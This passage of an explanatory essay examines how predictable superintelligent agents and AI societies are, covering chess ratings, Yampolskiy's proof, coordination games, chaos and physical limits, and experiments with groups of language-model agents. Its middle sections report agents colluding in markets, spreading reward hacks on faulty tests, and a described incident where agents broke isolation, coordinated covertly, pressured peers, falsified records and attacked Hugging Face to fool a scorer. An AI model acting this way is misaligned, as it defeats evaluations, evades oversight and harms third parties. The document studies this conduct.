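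A commenter on the entry objected that anyone with a copy of a chess program could work through its calculations on paper. According to the slides *Chess and Informatics*, IBM's Deep Blue, which beat world champion Garry Kasparov in a 1997 match, examined about 200 million positions a second. At one position a minute, a person would need about 68,000 years to work through three minutes of Deep Blue's calculations. The chess argument therefore applies only to predictions made in time and without an equally fast machine.

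The computer scientist Scott Aaronson notes in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013) that a predictor needs only a bit more computing power than the agent it predicts. It would also need a full description of the agent and of everything the agent was going to see. To predict a whole society this way, it would have to build a copy of that society and run the copy faster than the original.

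### Uncertain moves and predictable results

Yudkowsky's entry *Vingean uncertainty* uses that term for being unable to predict a smarter agent's actions while still expecting it to reach its goal. As the agent gets more capable, we become less sure of its next move and more sure of the outcome. The Elo system, which chess federations use to rate players, puts a number on the second part:

E = 1/(1 + 10^(−D/400))

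Here D is the gap between two players' ratings and E is the stronger player's expected score, where a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half.

| Rating gap | Expected score of the stronger player |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 |
| 200 | 0.76 |
| 400 | 0.91 |
| 800 | 0.99 |

Suppose you play chess against someone rated 800 Elo points above you and can guess 40% of their moves. Your chance of guessing all their moves in a 40-move game is about 1 in 10^16, but you can still predict that you will probably lose, since you can expect to score only about one point in a hundred games. When the gap is small, both the moves and the result are hard to predict. Deep Blue's score against Kasparov corresponds to a gap of about 58 points under the Elo formula, which would make the computer only a slight favourite in each game.

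Yudkowsky used an imaginary chess program, RandomBlue, to show that forecasts of a stronger player's moves leave out some of what you can predict about the result. RandomBlue picks each move at random, using the probabilities you would give to Deep Blue's possible moves. Your forecasts for the two programs are therefore the same on any single turn, but you should expect to lose to Deep Blue and may well beat RandomBlue. If Deep Blue makes a move you thought unlikely, the move is probably stronger than you realized, whereas the same move by RandomBlue is probably a blunder.

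In *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky gives the example of a friend who drives him to the airport through an unfamiliar city. He can't predict a single turn, but he can predict that they will arrive, because he knows where his friend wants to go and that his friend can drive. One commenter thought this was nothing special, because you can also set a thermostat to 20°C and predict the room's temperature without knowing when the heating will switch on.

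The commenter was right that the prediction requires only a known goal and a system able to overcome whatever gets in the way, not a superior mind. The forecast of the room's temperature fails if someone changes the thermostat setting, or if the house loses heat faster than the boiler can supply it.

The chessboard also limits what a chess program can do. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* points out that a novice can't imagine everything a strong program might do on the board, but knows that it won't knock the board over. A superintelligence with access to factories, banks and laboratories would have no such limit.

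### The step that carries Yampolskiy's proof

In *Unpredictability of AI* (2019), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy turned the chess argument into a proof about superintelligence in general. He first assumes that a person could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions. That person could make the same decisions, and would therefore be as smart as the superintelligence. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person, so the assumption must be false.

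The proof relies on the idea that a person who can make the same decisions as a stronger mind is as smart as that mind. This holds only if the person can predict every decision, in every situation, in time to use it. Suppose someone predicts a chess program's moves correctly 99% of the time. They would get at least one move wrong in about a third of 40-move games, and a single mistake can lose a game. They could therefore predict nearly everything the program did and still be a weaker player.

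The step also assumes that being smart just means choosing well. A person who secretly reads the moves off a copy of the program plays as well as it does without understanding them. *Exploring the Constraints on Artificial General Intelligence* (2022) builds a theorem on a similar advantage. If a rational person has access to an AI's strategy, and the AI can't predict or control the person's mind, the AI can't outperform that person in every game. Without that access, the person has to act on a belief that may be wrong, and the result no longer holds. A forecaster's access to information may therefore matter as much as their intelligence.

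Yampolskiy claims only that people can't predict a superintelligence's specific actions "precisely and consistently", and he accepts that statistical predictions could do better than chance. The survey *Impossibility Results in AI* (2021) lists his paper under a longer title that limits the claim to "All Actions". Yampolskiy also concludes that AI can never be 100% safe, but this doesn't follow from the proof alone, because a machine would be safe if every action available to it were harmless, even if no one could predict which one it would choose.

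Shane Legg's *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* proves that for every program that predicts sequences of zeros and ones, there is a sequence on which all its predictions are wrong. Another program can generate this sequence by calculating each prediction and outputting the opposite. Legg defines a sequence's complexity as the length of the shortest program that generates it, and by this measure the sequence is at most slightly more complex than the predictor. A simple predictor can still succeed on some complex sequences. For example, one that always guesses zero will eventually predict any sequence that ends in endless zeros, however complicated its beginning.

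Legg's result implies that a predictor able to learn every sequence up to a certain complexity must be about that complex itself, even if it has unlimited time and memory. A simple predictor can learn some sequences more complex than itself, but not all of them. Complexity is not the same as intelligence, but this result resembles the chess argument.

### When past behaviour isn't enough

A chess rating helps predict the next game because the rules will be the same as in the last. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) study how well observers can predict an agent that moves to a new environment. They assume that the observers know the agent's goal and that the agent correctly understands the effects of its choices in its old environment.

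Their example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments. The outcome also depends on the patient's blood pressure. Observers can watch as many ordinary patients as they like, but at least two models of how the treatments work fit everything they see. The models disagree about patients who take a second drug that fixes their blood pressure at a particular level. The average success rates, worked out from the equations in the example, are:

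| | Ordinary patients, both models | Second drug, model 1 | Second drug, model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment A | 40% | 20% | 80% |
| Treatment B | 60% | 80% | 40% |

For ordinary patients, the AI prefers treatment B whichever model it has learned. For patients on the second drug, it prefers B under model 1 and A under model 2. People therefore can't tell from its past choices for ordinary patients which treatment it will choose for patients on the second drug, even though everyone knows it wants patients to recover.

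Bellot and colleagues call an agent *weakly predictable* in a new situation if observers can rule out at least one of its choices, and *strongly predictable* if they can rule out all but one. Prediction is easier when the new situation resembles one that was common in the old environment. A singularity would bring many situations that had never occurred before, so a long record of good behaviour would be weaker evidence than it looks. Developers can still test an agent in the new situation, or try to find out which model of the world it uses.

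Observers might know more medicine than the AI and still be unable to tell which model it had learned, so this difficulty doesn't come from the AI being smarter than they are.

### Two agents and two stable outcomes

In chess, both players want to win and only one can, but members of a society might have many different goals, some of them secret, and there might be no winner. Even if the agents' goals are known and they have no weaknesses, more than one outcome can still be possible.

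Suppose that two superintelligent agents, Ann and Bob, must each choose standard A or standard B for recording their contracts. They gain nothing unless they choose the same one. Ann's system suits A slightly better, and Bob's suits B. In each cell, Ann's gain comes first:

| | Bob chooses A | Bob chooses B |
|---|---|---|
| Ann chooses A | 3, 2 | 0, 0 |
| Ann chooses B | 0, 0 | 2, 3 |

Both choosing A is an equilibrium, because neither can gain by switching alone, and so is both choosing B. Ann should choose A if she thinks the probability p that Bob will is above 40%, since 3p is then greater than 2(1 − p). Bob should choose A only if he thinks the probability that Ann will is above 60%.

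A forecaster who knows that both agents reason perfectly might expect them to agree on a standard, but can't tell which one. Making the agents a thousand times more intelligent doesn't change the numbers in the table. If they can talk, they will avoid choosing different standards, but which one they choose may depend on who makes the first offer or on a coin toss. Ten independent choices between two standards would allow 1,024 different societies, all equally competent.

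Larger groups can also get stuck with a worse outcome. Suppose a million agents meet in random pairs. Two agents who meet gain 3 each if both use A, 2 each if both use B, and nothing if they differ. Using A gives an agent a higher average gain once more than 40% of the others use it. If 41% start with A and agents keep switching to whichever option has the higher average gain, everyone ends up with A. If only 39% start with A, everyone ends up with B, which is worse for all of them.

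Clever agents might escape the worse outcome by agreeing to switch together. Sweden did something similar in 1967, when the whole country switched from driving on the left to the right. But this requires the agents to agree on what would be better, and Ann and Bob don't. Someone who knew only that the Swedes were excellent drivers also could not have predicted which side of the road they would use.

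Rational agents may even be unable to predict one another. *On the impossibility of predicting the behavior of rational agents* (Foster and Young, 2001) studies repeated games in which players don't know each other's tastes. In one example, two people each show heads or tails once a day. If the coins match, B buys A an ice cream cone or a milkshake. If they differ, A buys B a Coke or a bag of chips.

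Suppose B expects A to show heads with a probability of 12.7%. Unless B values heads and tails exactly equally at that probability, B will always choose the one it values more. If A predicts that choice correctly, A will match it. But if B predicts A's response, B will switch, and A's prediction will be wrong. So at least one of them must be predicting badly.

Foster and Young claimed in a draft that this happens in almost every period, but in the published version they claimed only that it happens "a positive fraction of the time". Their players also learn only from each other's moves. Software agents that could inspect each other's programs might do better.

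An outside observer may also have an easier task than the players. In simple games of this kind, if each player keeps responding to the other's average past behaviour, the proportions of heads and tails approach an equilibrium over time. Someone who watched for a thousand days might predict the proportions over the next thousand quite well, while the players kept misjudging each other's next move.

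### Three limits that affect every forecaster

The philosopher Karl Popper argued in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957) that nobody can predict the course of human history by scientific methods, because history depends heavily on new knowledge and nobody can know today what people will only discover tomorrow. Someone who could explain in 1900 how to build a transistor would already have invented it. This resembles the chess argument, with the society's future self in place of the better player. A superintelligent society couldn't foresee all its own discoveries either.

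However, people can often predict that a discovery will come, or what it will do, without knowing how it will work. For decades, chip companies used Moore's law to plan for chips that nobody yet knew how to make. Popper's argument is much stronger against forecasts of discoveries that create a new field, because nobody can plan for a product they haven't imagined. A superintelligence might also predict many human discoveries, since it could already have made them, but that doesn't help us predict the discoveries it will make.

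Small differences can also ruin a forecast. AI Impacts gives the example of a pinball bouncing between round disks. Any uncertainty about its position grows by a factor of about five at each bounce, so after 12 bounces an error the size of an atom has grown to the size of a disk:

10^−10 metres × 5^12 ≈ 2.4 centimetres

Someone who measures a pinball's position to a tenth of a millimetre can predict about three bounces. Measuring it a million times more precisely adds only about nine more bounces. Nobody can measure its position more precisely than the size of an atom, so intelligence wouldn't help beyond that point. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* quotes Neil Lawrence's observation that forecasts normally have a time horizon beyond which "things become too misty to compute".

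Even a chaotic process can have predictable features. Gravity will eventually bring a pinball to the bottom of the machine whichever way it bounces. Nobody can forecast the weather in London for a particular day ten years from now, but July will almost certainly be warmer than January. A forecaster with some control over the process can do even better. A good pinball player doesn't need to predict 12 bounces, because she can wait for the ball and hit it again. A superintelligent society might make parts of its world more predictable in the same way, by intervening as events unfold.

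Averaging doesn't help when a small difference has lasting effects. The million agents above end up with different standards depending on whether 39% or 41% of them start with A. If a few early accidents decide whether that share is above or below 40%, averaging over the agents' later behaviour won't remove the uncertainty.

A forecast can change what it forecasts. If a newspaper predicts that a bank will run out of money, customers may withdraw their savings and make the prediction come true. An agent that learns what someone expects it to do can do something else. Aaronson argues that this doesn't stop one agent from predicting another, as long as the predictor keeps the prediction secret.

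A forecaster can account for the effect of making a forecast public. Suppose that 80% of agents would use a certain data centre if nobody published a forecast, and that each percentage point in a published forecast lowers that share by 0.6 points. A forecast of 80% would lower the share to 32%, but a forecast of 50% would lower it by 30 points, to 50%, and so would be correct. The economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani showed in 1954 that a correct public forecast exists under fairly general conditions, mainly that people's reactions change continuously with the forecast and that the outcome stays within fixed limits.

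A forecaster who announces a prediction has to know how people will react to it. That would be hard with minds unlike ours, especially if some of them wanted to prove the forecaster wrong. If an agent choosing between two actions always takes the one the forecaster didn't announce, no announced prediction can be correct.

### What remains predictable

Physics limits superintelligent agents as much as it limits us. Genewein and colleagues list several such limits, including Bremermann's limit on how fast matter can compute and the Bekenstein bound on how much information fits into a region of a given size and energy. Building things takes time, and so do experiments that nobody can simulate accurately. Logic limits them too. For example, no program can correctly decide, for every program, whether that program will ever stop.

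These limits let us rule out some things with great confidence. For example, an ordinary computer could not try every possible 512-bit secret key in any practical amount of time. Bremermann's limit is about 1.4 × 10^50 bits per second per kilogram. Even if all the ordinary matter in the observable universe worked at that rate and tested one key per bit, the search would take more than 10^43 years.

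But a superintelligence might not have to try every key. A quantum search would need only about 10^77 steps, a flaw in the cipher might reduce the work much further, and a thief who found the key written down would need no computing. Showing that an exhaustive search won't work is therefore little evidence that the secret is safe.

Genewein and colleagues also warn that the limits they list don't make it easy to predict whether a superintelligence could cure ageing, simulate a full human brain or restore the pre-industrial climate. Limits from complexity theory, which studies how much time and memory problems require, often describe the worst case, and approximate methods can do far better in practice. Some of these limits are also unproven. Genewein and colleagues mention that AI systems have produced "candidate refutations" of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which says roughly that the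 time needed to solve some well-known logic puzzles grows exponentially with their size. These refutations may turn out to be wrong, but the hypothesis is still a conjecture, so people can't treat it as an established limit like the speed of light.

Averages and totals are often easier to predict than individual behaviour. Yampolskiy cites work by Israeli and Goldenfeld on grids of cells that change according to fixed rules. For some of these grids, the only known way to predict each cell is to run the whole process, but Israeli and Goldenfeld found that simpler rules could still describe some of the grids' large-scale behaviour.

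A weaker mind can best predict the overall behavior of a society when its members' choices are at least partly independent. If a million agents each choose between two options by tossing their own coin, the share choosing the first will almost always be between 49.8% and 50.2%. But if they are copies of one program and all use the same coin toss, the share will be either 0% or 100%, and a larger population won't make it easier to predict which.

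Some outcomes are likely because many different paths lead to them. Agents with very different final goals may all seek energy and computers, a tendency called instrumental convergence. *Vingean uncertainty* uses a similar idea to explain how people could recognise intelligence in a giant alien machine without knowing its purpose. Superconducting cables would suggest that someone had designed the machine to move electricity efficiently, whatever the electricity was for.

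Bostrom made a bolder prediction in a comment on Vinge that Yampolskiy quotes. He expected a superintelligence to spread through space in a growing sphere, at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. He also thought the values its builders might plausibly choose would narrow the future to a fairly small number of possibilities. But the future narrows this way only if those values survive and one set of them prevails. If several powerful agents with different values have to reach agreements, the number of possibilities grows again, as it did for Ann and Bob.

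### Ten claims about a superintelligent society

The following table sorts ten claims by how well people could know them now. The ratings are rough and assume that such a society exists.

| Claim | How well people could know it now | Why |
|---|---|---|
| No program will decide correctly, for every program, whether it stops | Certain for ordinary computers | There is a mathematical proof |
| Nobody will send a message faster than light | Almost certain | It would contradict very well-tested physics |
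| Nobody will forecast the exact weather on a given day ten years ahead | Very likely, unless they control the weather | Tiny errors grow too quickly |
| Agents with large, open-ended goals will seek energy and computers | Likely | These help with almost any such goal |
| Pay will fall towards the cost of running a mind | Likely if copying is cheap, sellers compete and no law prevents it | The argument doesn't depend on what the minds think |
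| The society will cure ageing | Uncertain | No known limit forbids it, but this doesn't show that anyone can do it |
| One agency will control everyone else | Uncertain | It depends on timing, defences and the agents' goals |
| The society will treat people well | Very uncertain | It depends on goals and institutions that don't exist yet |
| Its best theory of gravity will be a form of string theory | Hardly at all | The right theory may be one that nobody has thought of |
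| It will use standard A for contracts, not an equally good standard B | Hardly at all | Both choices are stable, and an accident may decide between them |

The claim about ageing could move up the table without any new knowledge about superintelligence, because ordinary medical research might show how to achieve it. Today's choices, however, could make the claim about people true or false. A developer that gave this claim a 50% probability and then trained its systems better would have good reason to change the forecast. Experiments with groups of present-day AI agents might also help, though Bellot's medical example shows why good behaviour in one environment doesn't guarantee it in another.

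## What groups of AI agents have done so far

Nobody has observed a society of superintelligent agents, but thousands of ordinary AI agents have coordinated, traded and cheated together. Most did so in experiments, and some in an unplanned incident. All ran on large language models, which learn mainly from human text, so their behaviour may reveal as much about that text as about artificial minds in general.

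### Agreeing on a letter

*Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) describes an experiment similar to Ann and Bob's choice between two contract standards. In each game, two agents picked at random from a group of 24 each name a letter from a list of ten. Both gain 100 points if the letters match and lose 50 if they don't. Each agent remembers only its last five games, and its instructions don't mention that it belongs to a group.

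With three of the four language models, the whole group settled on one letter within about 15 rounds. The oldest model took longer. Groups of 200 agents also reached agreement. No agent was aiming for group-wide agreement, since each was only trying to match its current partner.

Groups were more likely to settle on some letters than others. When agents could use the whole alphabet, the groups settled on A, because individual agents nearly always tried A first. Groups that had to choose between Q and M also favoured one of them, even though individual agents had no clear preference. In their first game, agents running on the model Llama 3.1 chose M 50.8% of the time, which is statistically indistinguishable from a coin toss. By the third game they chose it about 56% of the time, and the groups tended to settle on M.

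Ashery and colleagues traced this to how agents responded to failure. Agents almost always kept a letter that matched their partner's and switched from one that didn't. After two failures, however, they favored M. Those that had played M and then Q chose M next 85% of the time, while those that had played Q and then M chose Q only 45% of the time. M's small advantage then grew because agents that chose it met more and more partners who did the same.

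These results qualify the claim that nobody can predict which of two equally good standards a society will adopt. Q and M earned the same rewards, and individual agents showed no preference between them when tested, but someone who had watched the group play twenty times could probably have predicted which one it would adopt the next time. Forecasters would not have twenty earlier runs of a superintelligent society to learn from.

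The researchers also tested how easily a few stubborn agents could overturn a convention. In experiments with people, a stubborn minority needs to make up about 25% of a group to convert the rest. Among the language models, the figure ranged from 2% to 67%, depending on the model and which letter the group had settled on. At 2%, one stubborn agent in a group of 48 was enough. Groups running on Llama 3.1 abandoned the weaker letter without any stubborn agents.

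Every agent in a group ran on the same model, and nothing important depended on which letter they chose. Agents with different models, or with a stake in one of the options, might be much slower to agree.

### Dividing a market

*Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (Lee, Bu and colleagues, 2026) reviews experiments in which language models ran competing firms in Cournot markets, where each firm decides how much to produce and the price falls as total output rises. The agents colluded and divided markets between them without being told to. Unlike a shared convention, which helps everyone who uses it, collusion helps sellers at their customers' expense.

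Collusion is tempting because it can raise every firm's profit. Suppose two firms have no production costs, and the price in dollars is 12 minus the number of units they make together. If they compete, each makes 4 units, the price is $4 and each earns $16. If they collude and each makes 3, the price rises to $6 and each earns $18. But a firm that secretly goes back to 4 units earns $20 and leaves its partner with $15.

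If the firms sell two such products, they can divide them so that each sells only one. Each then sells 6 units at $6 and earns $36, compared with $32 from competing in both markets. This deal is also easier to police, because any sale of the other firm's product breaks it.

Lee and colleagues also cite a study in which strict enforcement of rules curbed collusion. Many of the market experiments involved only two agents and a fixed way of interacting, so they provide little evidence about markets with hundreds of sellers. They are still relevant to Hanson's forecast that pay would fall to the cost of hardware, because that forecast depends on sellers competing.

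### How a cheat spreads

*Reward hacking* means getting a passing score by exploiting a flaw in how the work is graded. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments, with 20,111 agents, on how it spreads. Each agent received a programming problem in which one of the tests expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. The instructions were not to tailor code to the tests, and to stop and explain if the task couldn't be completed. An agent counted as cheating if it tailored its code to pass the faulty test, for example by returning the wrong answer on purpose.

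Some agents worked alone, and others could read code that their teammates had submitted, usually with a label that said whether the system had accepted it. The following figures come from several experiments with the same model:

| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing, because it worked alone | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's accepted cheat | 94% |
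| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the decision and penalised the cheater | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had almost always rejected | 34% |

The first agents to cheat did so without an example to copy. Of 68 agents told that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests, 30 cheated without seeing anyone else's work, compared with 4 of 68 agents that weren't told this.

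Warnings from honest agents worked well if they came early. When agents could see one cheater's unlabelled code, 61 of 80 cheated, but only 12 did after one warning and 2 after two. Once the system had accepted a cheat, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning. Vaid thinks this may help explain a case study by Paglieri and colleagues, in which some agents doing research together reported a cheat to the whole group but had no tools to stop it from spreading.

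Vaid also planted one persistent cheater in networks of 256 agents, where each agent could see the code of six neighbours. The share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds, but only to 12% when honest agents posted warnings. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. When the networks moved on to a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated.

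The cheat may spread because agents treat the label "accepted" as permission, much as people break rules more readily when they see others do so with approval. Or agents may copy the cheat because it works when every honest method fails. Changing only the label changed how many agents copied the cheat, which supports the first explanation. But many agents also copied rejected cheats, so having a method that works probably matters too.

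Cheating doesn't always spread. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Related models may behave differently, since Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than one of OpenAI's models. The result may also not hold in other settings, because all of Vaid's tasks were programming problems with one faulty test, and most of the experiments began with a planted cheat.

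### Twelve hundred agents on a message board

In July 2026 OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in a test of hacking ability. Each agent was supposed to work alone. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them found a way to leave messages for one another. They exchanged over 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

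Many of the agents had tasks that a flaw in the test made impossible, so they shared the aim of fooling the automated scorer. One agent reacted to the message board with "OH MY GOD!", and more than 50 agents had joined within a few hours. They mostly asked questions and requested help on the first evening, and later mostly shared information and ideas. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

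The agents soon divided up the work. One became a coordinator and sent hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of those on the board while it was active. The recipients often passed parts of their work to others. Of 30 agents that METR picked at random, 9 had received work that traced back to this coordinator. The agents also adopted signals such as HOLD, VETO and STOP to avoid disrupting one another's projects, though they sometimes conflicted anyway.

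Some agents volunteered for experiments that were likely to ruin their chance of passing but would give the group useful information. The coordinator assigned recruiters to find agents with little budget left, and the recruiters sometimes pressured them heavily. One recruiter told an agent that it had no score left to lose and that its experiment could save hundreds of others.

Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% joined it. In their written reasoning, the agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but they joined because they thought it would help the group's research and because they were generally inclined to help their "peers". One researcher noted that the agents' training had included collaborating with other agents in some cases, which could explain this. They may also have treated messages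 from other agents as instructions.

Much of their effort rested on a mistake. Within hours, the agents had found a shortcut to the answers the scorer checked for, but they didn't rely on it, because they believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained those answers. Hundreds of agents spent days trying to get around this check. As METR understands it, OpenAI had not set one up, so the shortcut would have worked. About 95% of the agents in the attack were copies of one model, which may have made it less likely that any of them would question the belief. But the belief came from a published paper describing the test, and a team of people who read it might have made the same mistake.

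The incident offers some evidence that a group of near-identical models can achieve more than its size alone would explain, a question Genewein and colleagues had left open. METR thinks the group reached several milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably would not have reached, even with much more time. However, the group found no general way to fool the scorer during the period METR studied. METR also couldn't tell how much of the coordination was useful and how much was a distraction.

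The investigation had limits. Three people spent six days at OpenAI with about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning, most of them extremely long. They had to rely on AI agents to read most of this material, and those agents made errors and sometimes sided with the agents they were studying. The reading agents also used one of the two models involved in the attack. At least 7% of the records contained entries that the agents under investigation had falsified, though METR found only small, obvious tests of this kind.

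### A debate inside one model

Some researchers think even a single model can contain something like a society. *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (Kim, Lai and colleagues, 2026) examines the notes that reasoning models write before they answer a question, comparing two such models with ordinary versions on 8,262 problems.

On a chemistry problem, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 repeatedly objected to its own suggestions, while the ordinary version, DeepSeek-V3, went straight to a wrong answer. After adjusting for the length of the models' written reasoning, Kim and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1 was about 35 percentage points more likely than DeepSeek-V3 to ask and answer its own questions, and 21 points more likely to switch between points of view. Another language model identified these behaviours, and its ratings agreed fairly well with a person's.

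Kim and colleagues then trained small models, rewarding them only for correct answers in the right format. The models nevertheless began to question themselves and change perspective. Models that had first learned from examples of dialogue improved faster than those that had learned from monologues, especially early in training.

Evans and colleagues, two of whom worked on this study, conclude that robust reasoning is a social process even within one mind, and suggest that the next intelligence explosion is in a sense already here. The experiments support the weaker conclusion that checking your own work is useful. Human writing often presents such checks as a conversation, and the small models had been trained on a great deal of it before the experiments began, so the rewards may have strengthened a habit they already had. A mind that had never been exposed to human text might check its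 work in a way that doesn't resemble a debate.

### Which of these groups are societies?

Lee and colleagues propose four properties that a group of agents needs before it counts as a society. Each member must have its own objectives and be able to pursue them even when they conflict with everyone else's. The group must have shared rules and a way to enforce them. The agents must make their own decisions. Finally, there must be many of them, and they must keep influencing one another.

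These criteria exclude some familiar systems. Agents that plan, write and review one piece of software have different jobs but share one objective. A chatbot with a billion users has scale, but its conversations don't affect one another.

Moltbook, a social network on which AI agents post, comment and vote, is harder to interpret. Evans and colleagues see it as one of the "embryonic glimpses" of a world with billions of interacting minds, and Lee and colleagues agree that it is large and complex enough to be one. But public posts don't show whether an agent or its owner decided what the agent wrote. For example, an agent's complaint about its owner may be a joke the owner told it to post, so it's unclear from the posts how much of the activity humans prompted.

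In the following table, the first three rows follow Lee and colleagues, and the others apply their criteria to the remaining groups:

| Group | What it has | What is missing or unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Letter game | Agents that make their own decisions | Separate objectives, complexity |
| Market experiments | Competing objectives | Scale, freedom to act in new ways |
| Moltbook | Scale and complexity | How far agents act on their own decisions and objectives |
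| Vaid's networks | Shared rules, hundreds of agents | Conflicting objectives, a history beyond a few rounds |
| July 2026 message board | Separate tasks, independent decisions, scale | Enforceable rules, a history beyond a few days |
| Debate inside one model | Different points of view | Separate members |

Lee and colleagues conclude that no existing system fully meets their standard. The message board arguably came closest, even though OpenAI had meant to keep its members apart. It was weakest on rules, because the agents broke the rule meant to isolate them, and a signal such as STOP worked only if others chose to respect it. Lee and colleagues require the host system to impose the rules, which seems too strict, because people have often formed communities and made their own rules.

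Lee and colleagues' first criterion would also apply to the vast collective of near-identical minds that Genewein and colleagues describe. If those minds all served a single objective, the collective would count as a hive mind rather than a society, however intelligent it was.

### What might carry over to more capable agents

The message board had about 1,200 members. Genewein and colleagues calculate that if recent trends continued for another decade, effective computing power would grow by a factor of ten billion. For every AI instance that can run today, there could then be more instances than there are people. Findings from groups of a few hundred or a thousand may not hold at that scale.

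Extrapolating to more capable agents is harder, because the experiments show no clear trend in how group behaviour changes with ability. In the letter game, two successive generations of the same model family had the highest and lowest thresholds for overturning a convention. In Vaid's experiments, one accepted cheat raised cheating from 9% to 86% in an older OpenAI model, from 17% to 58% in a newer one, and from 44% to 96% in another new model.

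A finding's cause is a better guide to whether it will last. Some findings depend mainly on the agents' situation. Shared conventions emerge even in a simple mathematical model of the letter game whose agents only remember past plays and guess. Collusion raises sellers' profits whether the sellers are people or programs, and agents with the same problem benefit from sharing what they learn. Superintelligent agents would face similar incentives, although they might negotiate a convention in one step instead of reaching it by trial and error.

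Other findings probably depend on training. The agents' preference for M, the weight they gave to the word "accepted" and their tendency to help peers may come from human text or from later training to be helpful. Developers could strengthen or remove such habits. Agents in the same situation can also behave in opposite ways, as Claude and the other models did in Vaid's experiments.

Some of the agents' behaviour depended on their weaknesses. A superintelligent group would probably have found out whether the scorer's extra check existed before spending days trying to get round it. The July failure therefore gives little reassurance about what a more capable group could do.

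Researchers can't always tell these causes apart. The volunteers in July may have imitated human stories of self-sacrifice, followed their training to collaborate, or reasoned that an agent with no chance of passing had nothing to lose. The third explanation would apply to any agent that cared about more than its own run, much as Hanson's short-lived copies might accept ending. Researchers could test it by asking for volunteers among agents that still had a good chance of passing. If those agents refused, the July sacrifice would look more like a calculation than a general willingness to put the group first.

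### Whether anyone predicted this

Existing theories predicted some of the results. The mathematical model of the letter game correctly predicted that groups would agree, and it matched the overall course of the experiments. It also predicted that equally good letters would be equally likely to win unless individual agents were already biased, but in the experiments some letters won more often even without individual bias. Earlier theoretical work had estimated that a minority of between 10% and 40% was needed to overturn a convention, a much narrower range than the one found with language models.

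Vaid used research on human conformity to predict that agents would copy a cheat mainly because the system had accepted it. He recorded his predictions before running each experiment. Acceptance had a large effect, but in one experiment most agents also copied a cheat that the system had labelled rejected.

The general idea behind the July incident was also familiar from Omohundro and Bostrom's work on instrumental convergence. A comment under Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* similarly suggests that communicating, hiding information and influencing the evaluator may simply be useful ways to complete a task. This explains the volunteers less well, because Omohundro and Bostrom also expected agents to protect themselves.

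Another, more specific warning sign was that, according to METR, OpenAI's agents had been using unauthorised message boards during training since May. Even so, one of the investigators was surprised by the attack and called it "absolutely wild" in the Planned Obsolescence post. Theories about what agents would want had suggested that some might break rules to get a better score, but not that hundreds would organise within three days and appoint recruiters.

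## How forecasts of the singularity have fared

People have forecast the arrival of superhuman machines for about sixty years, and some have also described what the approach to a singularity would look like. A forecast can be right about what will happen but wrong about when. For example, a prediction in 1970 that most people would carry a telephone by 1985 would have been correct except for the date.

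### Dates that have come due

I. J. Good thought it "more probable than not" that people would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. They didn't, but "more probable than not" could mean a 55% chance, and events with that chance fail to happen almost half the time.

In 1993, Vinge forecast that people would have the technological means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, by 2023. This is hard to grade, because nobody will know whether the computers of 2023 were powerful enough until someone builds a superintelligence and learns how much computing power it needs. Vinge also said he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence was created before 2005 or after 2030. He gave these dates because the writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for thirty years. No superhuman intelligence appeared before 2005,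 and 2030 has not yet passed.

Vinge based his forecast mainly on the steady improvement of hardware. He also wrote that if no singularity was coming, computer performance would start to level off in the early 2000s because engineers couldn't automate the design work. That hasn't happened. According to Genewein and colleagues, computing power per dollar has kept growing for six decades.

Kurzweil predicted in 2005 that machines would match human intelligence by 2029 and that the singularity would come in 2045. Neither date has arrived, and some company leaders have given earlier ones. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who expected systems "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things" by 2026 or 2027. Elon Musk predicted in late 2024 that an AI would be more intelligent than any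 single human by the end of 2025, but no system had clearly reached that level by then.

In a 2012 study, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala collected 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. Experts and non-experts alike most often predicted that it was 15 to 25 years away, and the predictions current at the time looked much like those that had already failed.

This pattern may reflect wishful thinking, but an honest forecaster can also keep postponing the date. Suppose someone gives a breakthrough a 3.4% chance each year and never changes that figure. The date by which they think it is as likely as not will always be about 20 years away. Even if that figure is right, there is a one in eight chance of going sixty years without a breakthrough.

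### What researchers expect now

AI Impacts, a research group, has asked AI researchers about dates four times. AI Impacts defines *high-level machine intelligence* as AI that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, without help. It defines *full automation of labor* as the point when, for any occupation, people could build machines that do the work better and more cheaply. The table gives the years by which the researchers as a group thought each had a 50% chance. The first three rows come from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) and the last from Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the results that AI Impacts published in September 2026:

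| Survey | High-level machine intelligence | Full automation of labor |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 |

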